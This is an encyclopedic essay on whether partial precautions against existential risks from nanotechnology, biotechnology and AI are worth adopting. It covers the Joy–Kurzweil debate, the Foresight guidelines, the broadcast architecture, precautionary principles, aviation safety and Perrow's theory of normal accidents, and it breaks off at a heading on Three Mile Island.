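# Imperfect precautions against existential risk from technology: the case for them and the objection that they cannot be trusted

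## The dispute over imperfect precautions

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Such risks are often discussed in connection with technologies such as nuclear weapons, engineered diseases, artificial intelligence and machines that copy themselves. A precaution is any rule or measure that people adopt before a disaster to make it less likely or less severe. Precautions against existential risk range from codes of conduct for scientists to sealed laboratories and international inspections, and none of them works perfectly. Among people who agree that the dangers are serious, some think that even a partial reduction of so large a danger is well worth having. Others think that a measure which fails unpredictably deserves little trust, and that it can increase the danger by making it seem under control.

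The case for partial measures usually starts from expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that a technology has a one in a thousand chance of killing all eight billion people alive. The expected loss is eight million deaths. A precaution that cuts that chance by a quarter saves two million lives in expectation, even though three quarters of the risk remains.

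Some precautions are ethical rules, such as professional codes or company pledges, which work only if people choose to follow them. Others are security measures, which make misuse or accidents harder even when somebody is careless or hostile. Many security measures are safeguards built into equipment or procedures, such as locks, sealed laboratories and second approvals. The distinction between rules and safeguards is not perfectly sharp, because safeguards also depend on people's choices. Somebody has to decide to fit the lock, and everybody else has to refrain from propping the door open.

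### Joy's case against shields

An exchange in 2000 between two American technologists set out much of the dispute. It began in April, when *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy wrote about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (the manipulation of matter on the scale of atoms and molecules). He thought self-replication set these technologies apart from nuclear weapons. One engineered virus, or one machine able to build copies of itself, can become a great many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also expected the newer technologies to be much easier to obtain, because they would require little beyond knowledge, which anyone can copy, while a nuclear weapon requires rare materials and closely guarded information.

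His worst case came from *Engines of Creation*, a 1980s book by the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler. Drexler imagined "assemblers", molecular machines that could build almost anything, including more assemblers. If some of them escaped and could feed on ordinary matter, they might outcompete living things and consume the biosphere, an outcome that people in the field called "grey goo". Joy also cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction from all causes at 30 percent or more. That figure is a considered opinion that no one can check against any record.

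Joy then asked whether defences could contain such dangers. His first example was the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for a shield against Soviet nuclear missiles. He quoted the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who thought that local defences might, at vast expense, let through only a few percent of the missiles, but that a shield over the whole country was "nonsense". If an attacker launched 5,000 warheads and the defence stopped 97 percent, 150 would still arrive. Clarke thought a total defence might be possible in a century or so, but he expected the same research to produce weapons far worse than missiles.

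Drexler had proposed an "active shield" of nanomachines that would patrol the biosphere and destroy dangerous replicators, much as an immune system destroys bacteria. Joy replied that nothing could stop such a shield from developing the equivalent of an autoimmune disease and attacking the biosphere itself. He wrote that robotics and genetic engineering, too, were too powerful to shield against in the time available, and that even a workable shield would have side effects at least as dangerous as the original threat. This is a very strong claim, since it requires every feasible defence to be as bad as the thing it defends against, and he gave no estimate to support it. Part of his confidence came from his work on computers. By his own account, he had spent twenty years trying to make them reliable without succeeding, and he had concluded that people overestimate their ability to design things.

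The remaining option was relinquishment, the choice not to develop a technology or a dangerous part of it. Joy's precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons, which was later embodied in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. He acknowledged that relinquishment would need a verification system like the one for biological weapons but on an unprecedented scale, with some loss of privacy and commercial secrecy. Scientists and engineers would also need to adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it.

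The inspections and oaths that Joy supports are imperfect precautions, because inspectors miss things and people break oaths. He therefore cannot reject a measure merely because it sometimes fails, and he probably did not mean to. He objected to shields because he thought they would come too late and would themselves be dangerous.

### Kurzweil's reply

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and technology forecaster who had first alarmed Joy in a 1998 conversation, replied in October in *Promise and Peril* (2000). He accepted most of Joy's diagnosis. He expected that an ordinary biotechnology laboratory would soon be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb, and he reported that in public debates he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought such scenarios impossible.

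He objected to the remedy. Nanotechnology, he argued, is no single project that a government could cancel; it is where the long trend towards smaller devices leads, and a great many separate groups are pursuing it for different reasons. A ban on the whole field would drive the work underground, beyond the reach of ethics and regulation, and leave the expertise with the least responsible people. It would also cost patients the treatments that the same research might produce. (Others have since taken up the question of whether giving up a technology is more dependable than guarding it.)

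Kurzweil recommended "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which researchers would give up particular dangerous designs but keep the field. He combined this with other professional guidelines, oversight by regulators, defences specific to each technology, and computer-assisted surveillance by the police, and did not claim that any one of these would be enough. He described his disagreement with Joy as one over "granularity", and it may have been smaller than their exchange made it look. Kurzweil took Joy to want certain fields abandoned entirely, but in places Joy wrote only of limiting those technologies that are too dangerous.

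### The Foresight guideline

Kurzweil's first example of fine-grained relinquishment was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that Drexler had founded to prepare society for nanotechnology. A workshop in Monterey, California, produced the first draft in February 1999, and the institute released a public version in June 2000. The guideline's central rule is that "Artificial replicators must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment."

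The document lists several ways for designers to meet this rule. They can make a device depend on an artificial fuel, or on a "vitamin" that does not occur in nature, so that it stops working if it escapes. They can give it an expiry date. They can also encrypt its blueprint so that a single copying error scrambles the whole, which prevents the device from evolving because a mutated copy has no usable plan. But the rule is an ethical one, and a developer who ignores it builds a device without these safeguards.

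The Foresight Institute acknowledged that enforcement would be "inherently imperfect" and put its hopes in unpredictable inspections with swift penalties, which might still be better than the alternatives. It pointed to the US National Institutes of Health guidelines on recombinant DNA, which privately funded researchers had continued to follow although nobody required them to. Joy took part in a discussion of the institute's draft in May 2000 and suggested that developers should have to carry insurance, so his distrust of shields evidently did not extend to every partial measure.

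There is little evidence that anyone would follow the guideline. The first company to endorse it was Zyvex, a nanotechnology firm whose chief executive expected professional ethics to compel developers to sign up. But the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000) shows that Zyvex employed two of the people who had helped write it. According to the Foresight Institute, version 4 took the form of scorecards on which professionals and companies would rate their own compliance from 0 to 5. Such ratings put no pressure on reckless laboratories to comply, though they may help conscientious ones find where they fall short.

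In its guidelines, the Foresight Institute argued against an international ban on the grounds that a ban that is 99.99 percent effective would leave development to the 0.01 percent who evade it. The institute seems not to have intended it, but the same argument applies to a voluntary guideline with 99.99 percent compliance. Evasion counts against both measures if one violator is enough to cause a catastrophe, and near-total compliance counts in favour of both if it greatly lowers the chance of one. The institute also had a separate reason to prefer guidelines, which was that a strict ban would leave law-abiding countries behind.

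### The broadcast architecture

Kurzweil's second example relies more on engineering. Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher who helped draft the guideline, had developed a design for replicating machines called the broadcast architecture. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) contrast it with living organisms and Drexler's original assembler, which carry complete plans for themselves on board. In the broadcast architecture, the plans stay in a central computer, which can be an ordinary machine of visible size under human control. The computer sends the molecular constructors a stream of simple instructions, for example as pulses of pressure, and they carry them out one at a time. A typical instruction, in an example that Freitas and Merkle reproduce, tells a constructor to move its arm one nanometre to the left. The constructors can build copies of themselves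 if the computer sends the right sequence, but they stop working if the signal stops.

Freitas and Merkle call the design "inherently safe" because a constructor can do nothing on its own. They add that constructors without stored plans are smaller and simpler, and that an operator can switch them quickly to a new product. These advantages give even a developer who cares nothing for safety a reason to choose the design, so compliance depends less on conscience than it would under a rule that only costs developers money.

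Kurzweil imagined a secure central server supplying replication codes to nanomachines, and he noted that biology has no equivalent. Every living cell that multiplies carries its own plans, so a bacterium that escapes from a laboratory can keep copying itself without an outside signal. He thought nanotechnology could be safer than biotechnology in this respect, but potentially more dangerous in others because nanomachines could be stronger and more intelligent than anything made of protein.

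The broadcast architecture protects well against accidents, at least on paper, but poorly against a builder who wants a machine that carries its own plans. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, conceded that a determined and sophisticated group could, with considerable difficulty, engineer replicators able to spread in nature. He also explained that "inherently safe" meant safer than systems without redundant layers of control, a much weaker claim than the phrase suggests. Kurzweil (2004), in *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit*, similarly conceded that each level of protection works only up to "a certain level of sophistication". He concluded that defenders would be in a race to keep a step or more ahead of those who misuse the technology.

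### The comparison with computer viruses

Nobody had built a molecular replicator in 2000, so neither side had a record of such machines escaping or being contained. Kurzweil looked to the computer virus, the closest existing example of an artificial entity that copies itself and spreads. When viruses first appeared, people feared that they would become sophisticated enough to destroy the networks they infected. Instead, a defensive system developed, which he judged largely effective. He put the damage from viruses at much less than 0.1 percent of the benefit people get from computers and networks, but did not show how he reached that figure. In his 2004 statement, he added that the defence had worked because knowledge about viruses was widely available to responsible people, and that restricting that knowledge would have slowed them down.

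One objection is that computer viruses do not kill people. Kurzweil agreed, but said that this strengthened his case. He argued that because viruses are rarely deadly, more people are willing to write and release them, and society's response is fairly relaxed. He expected a far more intense response to a replicator that could kill on a large scale.

This answers part of the objection, since it is plausible that fewer people would release something lethal and that governments would try harder to stop them. But a low ratio of damage to benefit is reassuring only where the damage comes in small amounts and the world carries on after each one. If defences stop 99.9 percent of releases, about ten out of 10,000 ordinary computer viruses get through, and technicians clean up after them. With only ten attempts to release a lethal replicator, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999¹⁰,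 or about 1 percent, if the attempts are independent. Kurzweil could fairly say that this is vastly better than having no defence, in which case the first attempt might well succeed, but Joy could fairly call a 1 percent chance of extinction appalling.

Virus defences improved because programmers learned from each outbreak what they had missed and still had a working network in which to fix it. A defence against an existential risk has to work before its designers have seen it fail at full scale. Greater effort on simulations and small contained trials can make up for some of that lost experience, but the history of computer viruses does not show how much.

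### What "unreliable" can mean

People who call precautions unreliable may be making any of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

Critics who say imperfect precautions cannot be trusted may mean that precautions sometimes fail. They do, but that alone is no reason to do without them. The human immune system lets colds through, and in autoimmune disease it attacks the body it protects. Jacobstein drew this comparison when he discussed defences against rogue replicators, and remarked that it "does not mean immune defenses are useless". Doctors suppress the immune system in some patients with autoimmune disease because there it does more harm than it prevents, but they do not suppress it because a patient catches colds. The choice depends on whether the patient is better off with the defence or without it. To judge that, one needs to know what would have happened without the defence,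 as well as how it has failed.

They may mean that nobody can know how often a precaution will fail. The broadcast architecture has no track record, unlike immune systems and door locks. This makes it hard to calculate an expected loss, which requires a probability. How much that matters depends on the decision. An engineer who cannot say whether a cheap safeguard removes 5 percent of a danger or 90 percent still has good reason to install it, provided that it adds no danger of its own. But the engineer should not use it to show that an experiment is safe enough to go ahead. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing on nanotechnology in 2003, the committee chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, granted that people had a poor record of predicting the effects of technology but said this was "not a reason to do nothing". He was right about adopting precautions, but his remark does not settle how far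 to rely on them.

Or they may mean that trusting a precaution makes things worse. This usually happens through false comfort, which is more confidence in a precaution than its real effect warrants. People who feel protected can then take more risk, which is called risk compensation. A phrase like "inherently safe" could do harm in this way if a regulator read it without Jacobstein's qualification and dropped an inspection as a result. Joy's fear about Drexler's shield is similar, but it does not depend on anyone's confidence, because a shield that attacked the biosphere would do so whether or not people had trusted it. If a precaution adds more danger than it removes, whether through false comfort or directly, there is a good reason to do without it. Tests of the equipment will not reveal the danger from false comfort, because that danger comes from what people do once the equipment is in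 place.

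## The case for precautions that only partly work

Defenders of a partial precaution need only claim that people are safer with it than without it, not that it will prevent a disaster. When the disaster would be existential, they appeal to the size of the stakes, the impossibility of learning from a final mistake, the burden of proof, and the value of delay. A person can accept some of these arguments and reject others.

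### A small cut in a large risk

Suppose that humanity faces a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe each year, independent of other years. The chance of surviving a century is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. A measure that only halves the yearly risk would raise that chance to 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61 percent. Even a measure that removes just a tenth of the yearly risk would raise it to about 40 percent. With a population of eight billion, that smaller gain would save about 300 million lives in expectation, so governments would be justified in spending a great deal on it.

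In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument from stakes without relying on any particular probability. He wrote that it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25 percent, but he called this his subjective opinion and thought the subject would deserve very serious attention even at about 1 percent. He also pointed out that an existential disaster harms future generations as well as the living, so the size of the loss depends on how heavily one discounts benefits to people who do not yet exist.

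Bostrom drew from this a rule of thumb to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He called it "maxipok". A partial precaution does well under this rule because it only has to raise that probability. He did not treat the rule as absolute, because people have moral aims besides avoiding global catastrophe.

Governments might not adopt partial measures even when they are worthwhile, because lower existential risk is, as Bostrom argued, a global public good. Everybody benefits from it whether or not they contribute, so each country has a reason to leave the expense to others. This argument does not show that any particular measure is worthwhile.

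### When the first failure is the last

People have learned to manage most dangers by suffering from them. Bostrom's examples include poisonous foods, car accidents, influenza, and the disasters at Chernobyl and Bhopal. Such things happened many times, and each time the survivors could change what they did. With an existential risk, he wrote, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." He concluded that people have to foresee new threats and pay for prevention before anything goes wrong.

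A precaution that nobody has tried against a real existential disaster deserves less trust than a measure with a long record, but doing nothing has no better record against such disasters. The demand for a proven measure is also hard to justify, because full proof would require the measure to face the disaster it is meant to prevent, and if it failed, no one would be left to improve it. A government that waits for proof will therefore have nothing in place when the first serious test comes.

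Bostrom applied the same reasoning to the first atomic bomb test, which some people at the time feared might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counted the test as the first existential risk that humans had created, because those who carried it out had to act on what they knew then. On this view, a precaution can be reasonable even if the danger turns out to have been imaginary.

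The argument is weaker where small disasters resemble large ones. Bostrom recommended monitoring epidemics, stockpiling drugs and rehearsing quarantines, all of which health services can practise on ordinary outbreaks. He thought more spending on these measures would probably be cost-effective even without the danger of extinction. But success against ordinary outbreaks may not carry over to an engineered disease. He described how Australian researchers, while trying to develop a contraceptive virus for mice, had made a strain of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. The vaccine failed badly against this strain but still gave mice a much better chance of survival.

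### Where the burden of proof falls

Disputes about unlikely disasters are often about who has the burden of proof. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Huw Price (2023) argued that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, wanted a slogan as memorable as "correlation is not causation". The "bar" in his title is the probability at which a risk deserves to be taken seriously.

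Price borrowed part of the reasoning from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Hospital emergency departments admit many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home someone who is having one would be much worse. Criminal courts accept that some guilty people go free, because convicting the innocent is worse. In each case, the side whose mistake would do more harm has to meet the higher standard of proof. Price inferred that anyone who wants to dismiss a possible existential risk needs a very strong case, while those who want it investigated need only a modest one.

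His historical example was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals on the booster rockets, had warned six months earlier of a catastrophe. On the night before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, they argued for hours against launching. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management claimed to aim for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission of inquiry, found that the agency's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

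If a shuttle launch has a 1 in 100 chance of killing its crew of seven, the expected loss is 0.07 lives. With eight billion people at stake, a probability of about 1 in 114 billion gives the same expected loss. The *Challenger* engineers could form a sensible judgement about 1 in 100 because they had designed the parts and studied their behaviour in the cold. No one can estimate a probability as small as 1 in 114 billion for a technology that does not yet exist, so people cannot use expected loss alone to decide which remote risks to dismiss.

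Price suggested listening to people with relevant expertise, and not doubting them merely because their warnings are unwelcome or because someone else stands to lose by them. He did not propose a fixed threshold. He was criticizing a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and attend to the harms AI was already causing. He replied that people could attend to both, and that the journal's editors lacked the expertise to be certain enough to dismiss the larger danger. He did not claim to know how large that danger was.

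His principle sets a low bar for taking a risk seriously and investigating it, but that does not imply a low bar for adopting every proposed remedy. For example, a hospital has good reason to run tests on a patient with chest pains, but it does not yet have reason to operate.

### Precaution as a rule for choosing

Precautionary principles tell people when to act. The best-known version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1992. It states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. A group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists produced a stronger version in 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. They held that precautions "should be taken" even when cause and effect are not fully established, and that the proponent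 of an activity should bear the burden of proof.

Several philosophers and lawyers have written versions of the precautionary principle specifically for catastrophes. The German philosopher Hans Jonas was concerned with actions that might endanger human survival. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, he proposed a "heuristic of fear", under which people give pessimistic forecasts more weight than optimistic ones. He thus made the severity of the threat his main condition. Critics object that systematically discounting good news distorts people's beliefs. One reply is that regulators can lean towards pessimism because their job is to prevent harm, while researchers looking for the truth should not.

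Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher known for his work on climate change, set more precise conditions. He started from "maximin", the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. As a general rule it is too timid. If one option pays either 7 or 6 and another pays either 15 or 5, maximin favours the first, giving up a possible gain of eight to avoid a possible loss of one. Gardiner therefore restricted the rule to situations that meet four conditions. He took the first three from the political philosopher John Rawls and added the last himself:

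- Nobody can know how likely the outcomes are, or any estimate is extremely insecure.
- The people deciding care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options they reject could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

Gardiner thought buying insurance was an everyday case of this kind. *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) says that scholars increasingly advocate catastrophic versions of the precautionary principle and that Gardiner's paper was seminal.

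The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, better known as a critic of precaution, has proposed two limited precautionary principles. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he argued for taking precautions against the worst case when a catastrophic outcome is possible. He gave three reasons: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians may delay without justification when the costs come now and the benefits much later, and risks with known probabilities differ from uncertainty, where the probabilities are unknown. His other principle applies when a harm is irreversible and regulators lack information about its size and likelihood.

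It is less clear that Gardiner's rule supports precautions that only partly work. In an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, reproduced in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a lake seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it but would harm animals that drink the water. Scientists disagree about whether it would work. If the lake's death counts as a loss of 12 and the harm to the animals as a loss of 5, the possible results are as follows.

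| | Treatment saves the lake | Lake would recover anyway | Lake dies in any case |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, the right choice is to do nothing. The worst result of the treatment is −17, because it may harm the animals without saving the lake, while the worst result of doing nothing is −12. An alternative rule, "minimax regret", compares each result with the best one achievable in the same circumstances. The greatest possible regret is 7 for doing nothing, if the treatment would have worked, and 5 for the treatment, if it was useless or unnecessary. Someone following this rule would therefore treat the lake.

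The same is true of an imperfect precaution against extinction. In the worst case, people make sacrifices for it and die anyway, which is slightly worse than dying without having made them. Bostrom made a similar objection to maximin. He wrote that because no one can eliminate existential risk entirely, maximin implies that everyone should start partying "as if there were no tomorrow". Gardiner's principle avoids this conclusion only because its conditions assume that the cautious option guarantees an acceptable minimum, and a measure that halves the risk does not guarantee one.

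Minimax regret suits partial measures better. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Chisholm and Clarke showed in 1993 that it favours a precaution of uncertain effectiveness if the damage from going without it would be large enough. In an all-or-nothing case like the lake, if the damage is D and the precaution costs C, the regret from omitting a measure that would have worked is D − C, and the regret from adopting a useless one is C. The rule therefore favours the precaution whenever D is greater than 2C. The damage from extinction would easily exceed twice the cost of almost any precaution. But because the rule takes no account of probability, it would also favour a worthless measure that somebody merely claimed might work.

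### Buying time

A halved risk is still dangerous if it never falls further. Cutting the annual risk from 1 percent to half a percent makes surviving a thousand years about 150 times more likely, but the chance is still only about 0.7 percent. Partial measures therefore look much more valuable if people use the time they gain to develop better ones.

Suppose that existential risk is 1 percent a year, and that a strong defence will cut it to 0.1 percent in fifty years. The chance of surviving the century would be about 58 percent. If an imperfect measure halved the risk during the first fifty years, the chance would rise to about 74 percent. The measure would help even if it were temporary, because it would make people more likely to survive until the strong defence is available.

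Bostrom's policy for nanotechnology depended on this idea. He expected destructive replicators to be easier to build than a reliable defence against them, so he proposed temporary limits on the technology, with thorough monitoring, until effective countermeasures were in place. More generally, he favoured "differential technological development", which means trying to slow dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them. In biology, this would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying the development and spread of biological weapons.

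*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) treats the value of waiting as the value of an "option". An investor can pay a small amount now for the right to buy or sell something later. Sunstein argued that regulators facing an irreversible harm of unknown size and likelihood should likewise spend something now to keep the ability to prevent it later. If they eventually learn that the danger is serious, they can still act, and if they learn that it was small, they have lost what they spent on the option.

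Delay does not always help, however. A rule that slows a dangerous technology and the defence against it equally leaves people just as exposed when the technology arrives. Delay may even make matters worse if the technology would have reduced some other danger. In 2002 Bostrom thought it better to get superintelligence (machine intelligence far beyond the human level) early rather than late, because it could help with other risks and speed up defences against nanotechnology. He acknowledged that it carried grave dangers of its own.

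He also distinguished technologies by how many violations people can survive. For chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, he wrote, imperfectly enforceable regulation might be all that was needed, because a few illegal producers do limited damage. With self-replicating nanomachines, "even a single breach could be terminal," so an imperfect rule is useful only if the first breach comes after a defence is ready. A rule that delays the first breach by twenty years helps if the defence takes ten years to develop, but on its own it cannot prevent disaster if the defence takes forty.

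### What aviation shows

Commercial aviation is often cited as evidence that imperfect precautions can add up to safety. Its fatal accident rate has fallen greatly since the early decades of airline travel, though pilots still make mistakes and parts still break. Cockpit checklists, pilot training, maintenance rules, warning systems and air traffic control each contributed by removing some of the danger.

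Precautions that are each modest can greatly reduce risk together. If ten successive measures each prevent 30 percent of the accidents that would otherwise remain, the accident rate falls to 0.7¹⁰, or less than 3 percent, of its original level. This assumes that each measure still prevents its share once the others are in place, and that no single fault defeats several of them at once.

In 2023, Price roughly estimated the present level of safety by assuming about 100,000 commercial flights a day and about three serious accidents a year, which gives roughly one accident for every 10 million flights. These are round numbers, and the true rate depends on which flights and accidents one counts. He suggested his estimate as a "very crude upper bound" on the risk that people should accept from AI that might threaten the species.

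It is unclear what the equivalent of a flight would be. If the figure applied to a single decision to release an AI system, a 1 in 10 million chance of killing eight billion people would mean an expected loss of 800 lives. If it applied to something that happened as often as flights do, there would be about three or four catastrophes a year on average. Airlines can keep operating after three crashes, but a limit on extinction risk has to apply to the combined risk from every occasion on which extinction could occur.

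Aviation is also limited as a model because the industry learned much of what it knows from crashes. Investigators recovered wreckage and flight recordings, worked out what had failed, and recommended changes for other aircraft. Regulators could then see whether accidents became rarer. The deaths were tragedies, but the people who had to learn from them were still alive to do so. We know the accident rate is low only because aircraft make tens of millions of flights a year. Ten thousand flights without an accident would not be enough to tell a risk of 1 in 10 million from one of 1 in 100,000.

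Part of aviation's method does carry over. Engineers can study component failures and near misses without waiting for a crash, and laboratories can investigate a leak that infected nobody. A technology that produces frequent, survivable warnings can improve much as aviation did. Designers have much less to learn from if a technology works without warning signs until a single fatal failure, and in that case the aviation record offers little assurance that imperfect measures will improve with time.

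### Whether precaution forbids everything

Sunstein's main objection to the precautionary principle, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), is that it cannot guide anyone who applies it consistently. He is criticizing the strong form, which demands regulation whenever an activity might be harmful, even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. But regulation can be harmful too, and so can doing nothing. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market until its safety is beyond doubt protects patients from side effects but leaves them exposed to the disease. If the possibility of harm is enough to rule out a choice, the principle rules out approving the drug, banning it and every compromise between the two.

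Sunstein thought that so many people find the principle helpful because they look at only some of the risks. People feel losses more strongly than missed gains, so they notice what a new technology might destroy and overlook what it might save. They tend to assume that nature is benign. They worry about dangers that come easily to mind, and about how bad an outcome would be without asking how likely it is. He gave most weight to "system neglect", the failure to consider how a regulation affects everything else.

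Some of these habits would make people too cautious about existential risks, but others would make them too relaxed. Bostrom suggested that people may take such dangers too lightly because nobody can remember an extinction. Judging whether a given fear is excessive therefore requires examining the danger itself, since psychology cannot settle the question.

Defenders of the principle reply that Sunstein has attacked a version few of them hold. The economist Alan Randall points out that the principle leads to paralysis only if any risk at all can trigger it and the risks of acting and not acting are about equal. Most formulations apply only to severe threats, and in many past cases one risk was much larger than the other. Regulating asbestos earlier, for example, would have imposed some costs on industry but spared many people from lung disease.

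This answer works well for asbestos but is less complete for existential risk, because severe threats can lie on both sides. Bostrom counted a lasting halt to technological progress as an existential disaster, along with extinction. On that view, a ban on a dangerous technology might prevent one existential disaster and contribute to another. Supporters of a "proactionary principle" put much more emphasis on the losses from forgone progress. Someone deciding whether to ban a technology cannot rely on severity alone and has to ask which disaster is more likely, how much each policy would change the odds, and whether people could reverse the policy later.

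Randall accepts part of Sunstein's criticism and argues that a sound precautionary principle must not recommend a measure that raises the overall threat. With this condition, the principle no longer forbids every option, but it becomes less distinctive because it requires much the same comparison of risks that Sunstein wanted. Its remaining distinctive claims are that missing evidence is not a reason to wait and that the comparison should include severe harms whose probability nobody knows.

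### Very small probabilities of very large losses

The argument from stakes can also seem to justify too much. Suppose someone claims that a new kitchen appliance has a one in a trillion chance of ending humanity. If we count only the eight billion people now alive, the expected loss is less than a hundredth of a life. If extinction would also prevent the existence of 10 quadrillion future people, and each counts fully, the expected loss is about 10,000 lives. A larger estimate of the future population or a slightly higher probability would justify almost any expense to stop the appliance, and no one can tell a one in a trillion chance from a one in a billion chance in such a case.

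Treating the loss from an existential catastrophe as infinite makes partial precautions harder to justify. A 1 percent chance of an infinite loss and a 0.5 percent chance of one both have an infinite expected loss, so halving the risk would appear to achieve nothing. Justifying partial precautions by expected loss therefore requires treating the loss as vast but finite. The alternative is to compare the probabilities directly, as Bostrom's maxipok rule does. Applied without limit, however, that rule would let a minute gain in safety outweigh every other good, which is a reason to keep it as a rule of thumb.

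The philosopher Neil Manson has raised a related difficulty for principles that call for precautions whenever a catastrophe is merely possible. Any precaution could itself conceivably lead to catastrophe. For example, a supernatural being might punish people who take precautions without evidence. If mere possibility is enough to justify a choice, people have no reason to choose between taking a precaution and forgoing it, since either could end in disaster.

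The usual reply is to require that a threat be plausible. Gardiner's demand for realistic outcomes does this, and the philosopher Henry Shue has called it an "anti-paranoia requirement". The ethicist David Resnik judges plausibility by whether a hypothesis is coherent, fits with what scientists know, and has precedents or close analogies. A self-replicating machine has a precedent in bacteria, whereas there is no known way for a kitchen appliance to destroy the world. The requirement therefore excludes some absurd cases without needing an exact probability.

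According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some defenders of precaution argue that once a very severe harm is scientifically plausible, its probability becomes almost irrelevant. A small difference in plausibility could then decide whether a threat justifies enormous sacrifices or none. It would be more sensible to act more strongly as the evidence grows, and to reserve the most expensive or dangerous measures for threats that are more than plausible. Cheap precautions need less evidence, so an extra inspection may be worthwhile against a danger that would not justify closing an industry.

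Many defenders can avoid the problem of tiny probabilities because they do not think the probabilities are tiny. A 1 percent chance of killing everyone alive is an expected loss of 80 million people, so somebody who accepts a figure near 1 percent can justify substantial precautions without counting future generations. The dispute is then about whether 1 percent is a reasonable estimate. Bostrom's 25 percent was an opinion, and an equally thoughtful person might give a far lower figure.

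### The total risk

All four arguments assume that the measure lowers total risk, including any risk the measure itself creates. In the earlier example, a precaution halved a yearly risk of 1 percent and raised the chance of surviving the century from 37 to 61 percent. If its side effects add 0.6 percentage points to the yearly risk, the total becomes 1.1 percent and the chance of survival falls to about 33 percent, even though the precaution still halves the original risk.

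Precautions can have harmful side effects even when the equipment works. Bostrom thought that if a country refused controls on dangerous nanotechnology, and persuasion failed, other countries might have to use force. He reserved this for extreme cases in which inaction would very probably lead to existential catastrophe. But a strike on a country with nuclear weapons could start a nuclear war, which he also listed as an existential risk. A milder rule could push research into secret laboratories, or lead officials to believe that they no longer need an inspection.

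Price's low bar for taking dangers seriously also applies to the dangers of precautions. If a credible chance of catastrophe justifies investigating a new technology, it also justifies investigating a precaution that might make catastrophe more likely.

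## The case that safeguards fail in ways nobody planned for

Ten modest precautions can together make flying very safe, but only if no single fault defeats several of them at once. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in some technologies, nobody can rule out such faults. He thought more warnings and safeguards would not free these systems from accidents, and might even create new kinds of accident by making the systems more complicated.

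### Complexity and coupling

In a later encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow explained the theory in terms of two properties. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts of a system affect one another in ways its operators did not expect and cannot easily see. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage of a process to warm an earlier stage, so a problem in the later stage can affect the earlier one, and operators often have to infer what is happening from indirect readings. An assembly line is much simpler, or "linear", because a fault in the middle does not interact in surprising ways with a fault near the end.

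The other property is tight coupling, which means there is little slack. Steps have to follow one another in a fixed order, nobody can pause the process to think, and the only substitutes are those the designers provided. Dams are tightly coupled but linear. Nothing stops the water once a dam breaks, but engineers can understand why it broke. Universities are complex but loosely coupled, since a department can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision.

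A nuclear power plant has both properties. Small failures can combine in ways that confuse the operators, and the damage can spread before they work out what is wrong. Perrow called this a system accident, or a "normal" accident, because it arises from the nature of the system, though it may be very rare. He placed nuclear weapons, military early warning and DNA research in the same corner of his chart as nuclear plants.

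He thought such accidents were inevitable because designs, equipment, procedures and operators are all imperfect, and some combination of small failures will eventually get past the safeguards. Designers cannot check every combination in advance, and each new safeguard adds parts that create more combinations. A system of 100 parts has 4,950 possible pairs of failures, and one of 200 parts has 19,900, not including combinations of three or more.

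Perrow thought better management would not solve the problem either. Tightly coupled systems need central control, because only people at the top can see the whole system and there is no time for discussion. But if the system is also complex, it needs decentralised control, because only the operators closest to a strange fault have much chance of understanding it. He doubted that an organisation could be centralised and decentralised at the same time. He concluded that society should redesign, scale down or abandon the most dangerous of these systems.

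### Three Mile Island

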